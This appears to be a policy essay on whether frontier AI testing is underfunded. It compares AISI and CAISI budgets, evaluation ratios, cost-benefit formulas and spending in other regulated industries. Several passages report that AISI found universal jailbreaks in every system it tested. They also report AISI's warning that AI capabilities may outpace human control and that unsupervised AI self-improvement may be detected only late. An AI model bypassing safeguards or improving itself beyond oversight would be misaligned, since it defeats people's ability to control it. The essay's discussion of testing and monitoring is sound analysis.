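Governments can limit conflicts of interest by making former officials wait before they take certain jobs. Britain's Business Appointment Rules cover senior civil servants' moves to outside employers, and in November 2026 the Civil Service Commission recommended modernising them. Long waits would make public jobs less attractive to researchers who expect to return to industry, the group Kratsios hopes to recruit for tours of duty. A government could pay former staff while they wait, but the money would come from the budgets that fund testing.

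## How could underfunding be measured, and does the charge hold?

The charge of underfunding is strongest for the American centre, CAISI, and for university groups that can't afford the newest tests, and weakest for Britain's AISI. But "underfunded" can mean at least four things: testing gets a small share of development spending, necessary tests go undone, an extra dollar of testing would be worth more than it costs, or other hazardous industries spend more. The same budget can look far too small by one of these measures and adequate by another.

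### Who makes the charge

*The Billion-Dollar Blind Spot* (2026), an AI-written article from gentic.news, quotes a social media post in which Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, makes the charge bluntly: "Billions of dollars going to training, thousands of dollars going to independent benchmarking."

Mollick is right about the billions. "Thousands" is about right for one run of one agent benchmark, but outside evaluators and the British and American institutes together spend at least $70 million a year. He may have meant only public benchmarks, which are a small part of that work. Even with the larger figure, the four leading developers spend roughly 350 to 1,200 times as much on research and training as outsiders spend on testing.

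Hugging Face's article on evaluation costs claims that academic groups, government institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits. This is convincing for academics, since testing six models three times each on PaperBench would cost more than $150,000. But that is only about 0.2% of AISI's annual budget, so the price of computing is unlikely to prevent AISI from running such tests.

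Politicians from both American parties think CAISI needs more funding. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a $100 million amendment but withdrew it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said she would have supported it, according to FedScoop.

No prominent researcher or official appears to have argued that frontier testing already gets enough money. The disagreement is mostly over whether money is the main limit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* lists financial problems alongside limited capacity and missing information. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Developing those tools would also take money, but it would fund research rather than more runs of existing tests.

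The British government comes closest to rejecting the charge. After reports that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI, a Cabinet Office spokesperson called AISI the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The dispute was about access rather than money, and even the world's best-funded institute can have too little funding.

### A small share of development spending

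The evaluation ratio directly compares spending on testing with spending on research and training. By the earlier estimates, outside testing equals about 0.1% to 0.3% of what the four developers spend on research and training, or 0.6% to 2.2% if their own tests are included. An accurate figure would require developers to publish their testing spending, using a common definition of testing.

Even a precise ratio wouldn't show whether testing was adequate, because nobody has established what the right share is. If a developer cut its research budget, the ratio would rise without any improvement in testing. The ratio is more useful for tracking one developer's priorities over several years.

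### Necessary tests left undone

A measure of coverage would be closer to what most critics are worried about:

> coverage = adequate tests completed in time ÷ tests judged necessary

To measure underfunding, someone would have to list the tests needed before a model's release and record why evaluators missed any of them. Suppose evaluators complete 25 of 40 tests, missing seven because the developer refuses access, five because no valid test exists, and three because they can't afford them. They would have completed 63% of the tests, but lack of money would explain only a fifth of the shortfall.

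Nobody appears to publish such a record. The scattered examples that exist have different causes. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) did not run one model on one benchmark because of the cost, while SecureBio cut back its assessment of GPT-6 Astra for lack of time.

The result also depends on who decides which tests are necessary. Evaluators could keep adding desirable tests so that no budget would be enough, while developers have a reason to keep the list short. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that lawmakers set the criteria, including how severe and reversible the harm could be, how independently the system acts, and whether existing oversight can already assess it. In the paper's example, a model both screens job applicants and drafts emails, and only the screening may need an independent check.

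### Whether an extra dollar pays for itself

An economist would call testing underfunded if another dollar of it prevented more than a dollar of harm. A simple version of the calculation is:

> expected benefit = chance of a serious flaw that current tests miss × chance that extra tests find it × chance that someone acts in time × harm prevented

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has such a flaw, and that another $10 million of testing would have a 20% chance of finding it. Suppose also that the developer would fix it in time in half of those cases, and that the fix would prevent $10 billion of harm. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $50 million, which is five times the cost of the testing.

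A second $10 million would probably achieve less, because testers would already have tried their best ideas. If it raised the chance of finding the flaw by only two percentage points, its expected benefit would be $5 million, half its cost. Testing would then be underfunded by $10 million rather than $20 million. If the developer acted on only one finding in 20, even the first $10 million would have an expected benefit of only $5 million.

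Evaluators could partly measure underfunding by planting known flaws in a model, giving teams different budgets, and counting how many flaws each team found. Some data exist on how much labour testing takes. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, reports that the institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours, roughly 40 times as long, in the next.

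Each finding now costs more. That could make further testing less valuable, because safeguards have improved and attackers need more time too. It could also make further testing more valuable, because a team that stopped after an hour would now wrongly conclude that the model was secure.

The result can depend entirely on the size of the harm, which nobody can observe in advance. Assuming $1 trillion in harm instead of $10 billion makes the estimated benefit of the same test 100 times as large. The formula also leaves out the cost of delaying a safe model after a false alarm, and the possibility that developers take more care when they expect outsiders to test their work. A developer that counts only its own losses may get a low estimate because much of the harm would fall on other people, which is a reason to expect too little testing even from a company that takes safety seriously.

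### Less than other hazardous industries spend

The Federation of American Scientists compares AI with cars, toys, aircraft, medicines and company accounts, all of which outsiders check. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly says that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food. Both comparisons concern who does the checking. Comparing how much industries pay for it gives much less consistent results:

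| Industry | Spending on checks | Share | Closest figure for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | $965 million on clinical trials per approved drug | 69% of research and development | 0.6–2.2% of development spending, including developers' own tests |
| Company accounts | $143 million in fees at General Electric in 2017 | 0.12% of revenue | 0.1–0.3% of development spending, outside testing only |
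| Nuclear power | $944 million budget of the American regulator in 2024 | Under 4% of generating costs | About 0.1% of development spending, AISI and CAISI only |

The drug figures come from *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016), which surveyed ten companies about 106 drugs. The figures include the cost of drugs that failed. The share for trials falls to 57% when the return that investors could have earned elsewhere is counted, because laboratory work comes earlier and ties up money for longer.

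Clinical trials are a poor comparison for AI testing because they also establish whether a drug works, which a company must know before selling it. They are expensive largely because patients have to take the drug and doctors must monitor them, often for years. An AI agent can finish a test in hours. But developers keep changing their models, whereas an approved drug stays the same molecule. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

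General Electric's 2018 proxy statement lists the fees it paid to KPMG, mostly for audits and related work. Its audit was unusually expensive, and most large companies pay a smaller share of revenue. By the standard of audit fees, outside testing of AI already gets a reasonable amount, but the comparison is imperfect because auditors check accounts against detailed rules that took decades to develop, while AI evaluators have few agreed standards. A large audit fee also doesn't guarantee accurate information for investors. In 2020 General Electric paid $200 million to settle American regulators' charges that it had misled investors, including about profits in 2017.

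The nuclear share is a rough estimate. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, put the average cost of generation at $31.76 per megawatt-hour in 2023. American reactors produced about 775 million megawatt-hours that year, so generation cost about $25 billion in total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. The commission's share of the cost of nuclear power is below 4%, because part of its budget goes to overseeing medical and industrial uses of radioactive material.

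*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that on-site evaluations are common in nuclear power and are only starting to become common in AI. But a reactor stays in one place, engineers understand many of the ways it can fail, and the regulator can order it to shut down. AISI can't order a model to be shut down, and a budget as large as a nuclear regulator's wouldn't give it that power.

The percentages also have different denominators. Some are shares of revenue or generating costs, which reflect a company's everyday operations, while the AI figures are shares of spending on research and training. Frontier research is unusually expensive because it needs so many chips, so any spending on tests looks small beside it.

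### Are the stakes high?

The case for spending more on testing depends on four claims: that the stakes are high, that current tests miss important risks, that testers would find those risks with more money, and that someone would act on the findings.

Some people in the AI industry think the risks are extreme. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to LBC. The strongest objection is that this is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, so nobody can check it against past cases. Some sceptics also suspect that AI companies exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to attract investors.

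However, testing can be worth paying for even without any risk of extinction. With the invented probabilities above, the first $10 million would break even if it could prevent $2 billion of harm. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that didn't involve modern AI, caused about $10 billion in damage. In November 2026, a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports him as saying only that they might have, and the government was still investigating.

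### Do present tests miss important risks?

In a letter dated 29 November 2026, which the government published the next day, AISI's directors told Burnham there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*; reported in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

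The letter's warning comes from people with unusually good access to unreleased models, but it is about safety techniques, which include ways of controlling models as well as testing them. Evaluators could measure a danger perfectly and still be unable to prevent it, so the letter supports research into control at least as strongly as it supports more testing. Better tests would still help, because researchers need them to find out whether a new safeguard works.

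According to UA.News, the letter also warns that signs of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement may appear only after this has begun. If so, a test just before release would be too late to catch it, and extra money might do more good if spent on continuous monitoring inside AI developers.

A sceptic could argue that testing already works, because AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, and those safeguards became much harder to bypass over time. But a count of known flaws doesn't show how many remain. METR's researcher found vulnerabilities at Anthropic, which suggests that the company's internal testing had missed at least some problems.

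If two teams tested the same model separately, the overlap in their findings would give a rough estimate of what both had missed:

> total flaws ≈ (flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B) ÷ flaws found by both

Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If one team found 20 flaws, the other found 15, and five were the same, the estimated total would be 60. The teams would have found 30 different flaws and missed about 30. The true number would probably be higher, since both teams are likely to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. Developers and outside evaluators could publish these counts without describing the flaws, but none appears to have done so.

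### Would more money find them?

Even if a new model costs ten times as much to train, running the same set of questions on it may cost little more. Evaluation spending could therefore fall as a share of development costs just because training has become more expensive.

Some models, however, do better when they use more computing for each answer, which can make them more expensive to test. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in remarks quoted by the newsletter Signal to Noise that measuring what a model can do with $1 million of computing might cost billions of dollars for each release. At $1 million per attempt, 20 attempts at each of 100 problems would cost $2 billion.

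Few users or attackers would spend $1 million on one problem, and evaluators can use cheaper attempts to estimate how performance would rise with more spending. That estimate could be badly wrong if a new ability appeared suddenly at a higher budget. Testing costs depend less on the price of training than on how long models can usefully work, how many versions developers release and how people use them. All three can grow quickly, but not necessarily at the same rate as training costs.

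AI may also make testing cheaper. Models already write test code, grade answers and search records of completed attempts. For example, Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help inspect HAL's records. Automation could let a small team test much more, which weakens any claim that the number of testers has to keep up with the number of developers.

However, someone has to check the automated work. On two of HAL's benchmarks, errors in the test environment affected about 40% of runs, according to Hugging Face. A system that read only the final scores could count those errors as model failures. The AI agents that helped METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI also made frequent mistakes. Automation reduces the labour per test, but it adds computing costs and leaves the hardest judgements to experts.

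The most serious objection is that money spent repeating a weak test achieves little. Hugging Face reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of one customer-service benchmark. More runs would have made the agent's score more precise, but the score would still have been misleading.

A standard formula separates the two kinds of error:

> typical error = √(systematic error² + random error² ÷ number of runs)

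Suppose a flawed test overstates a model's ability by ten percentage points, and chance adds a random error of about seven points to a single run. The typical error is then about 12 points. Averaging eight runs reduces it only to about ten, an improvement of about 16% for eight times the computing cost.

The money would be better spent on repairing the test. Experts can remove tasks that a model can pass by accident, keep some tasks secret and check whether the scores predict behaviour in real use. An evaluator with a fixed budget may have to choose between this work and testing the next model. HAL paused its evaluations of new models to concentrate on making its results more reliable.

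More money can't yet solve some problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of confidence for audits. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company they are checking. The paper says the top two levels aren't yet feasible and that current practice reaches only the lowest. It recommends funding research and early trials to change this. More funding could therefore help in the long run, but it couldn't pay for a top-level audit of a model due next month.

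### Would anyone act on the findings?

A more thorough test may change nothing if officials and developers can ignore the result. CAISI's tests apparently had little influence on the administration's decision to restrict exports of Anthropic's models, and President Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Outside scrutiny has sometimes led to changes, mostly technical corrections. OpenAI changed the training of gpt-oss after an outside review, and developers can fix the vulnerabilities that AISI reports. Public cases in which an outside evaluator's result made a developer cancel a release are harder to find.

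The response to AISI's letter was mostly political. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and committed to seeking an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion. These steps show that AISI can get a prime minister's attention, but not that more testing would change developers' behaviour. The letter also gave AISI's overall judgement rather than the result of one test.

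On the day the letter came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. WSOC-TV's report doesn't link the delay to AISI or any other outside evaluator. But the delay shows that a leading developer will sometimes slow down, and a convincing test result could give it a reason to.

Paying for more tests is most valuable where someone has already agreed to act on the results. A developer could commit to delaying a release if a model exceeded a stated threshold, or a government could require the delay. Without a commitment or requirement, the weakest part of the case for more funding could be the chance that someone acts on the results in time.

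### Is the shortage chronic?

Underfunding is chronic only if it lasts for years, and budgets since 2023 have followed very different paths. AISI had just over 30 staff in London in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, and about 200 in total by June 2026. Its planned annual budget fell slightly this year, but the government then promised it another £120 million. "Chronically underfunded" poorly describes an institute whose staff grew roughly sixfold in two years, although its work may have grown faster. Burnham has now also offered its expertise to other countries.

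The charge of underfunding fits CAISI much better. Its appropriation stayed at $10 million from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026. Assuming 3% annual inflation, it would buy about 6% less by the end of that period, while CAISI's workload grew to include more developers and more dangerous models. The White House's request for $28 million is the clearest official sign that the existing budget was too small for what the government wanted CAISI to do.

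Independent evaluators started with almost nothing, and METR's funding has grown rapidly since 2023. Unpredictable funding may be a more lasting problem for these organisations than low funding, because grants end and an evaluator can't safely hire permanent staff on the assumption that another grant will follow.

University researchers have complained about cost the longest. Running HELM on 30 models in 2022 cost roughly $100,000, or about $3,300 per model, according to Hugging Face. HAL spent about $4,400 per model in 2025. The price per model rose by only about a third, but HELM had nearly 60 times as many questions as HAL had tasks, so each test item cost far more in HAL. A single expensive agent run can now cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget.

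The shortage can get worse even when budgets grow quickly, if the amount of necessary testing grows faster. Yearly figures since 2023 on the share of necessary tests that were run, with the reason for each missed test, would show whether that has happened, but nobody appears to have collected them.
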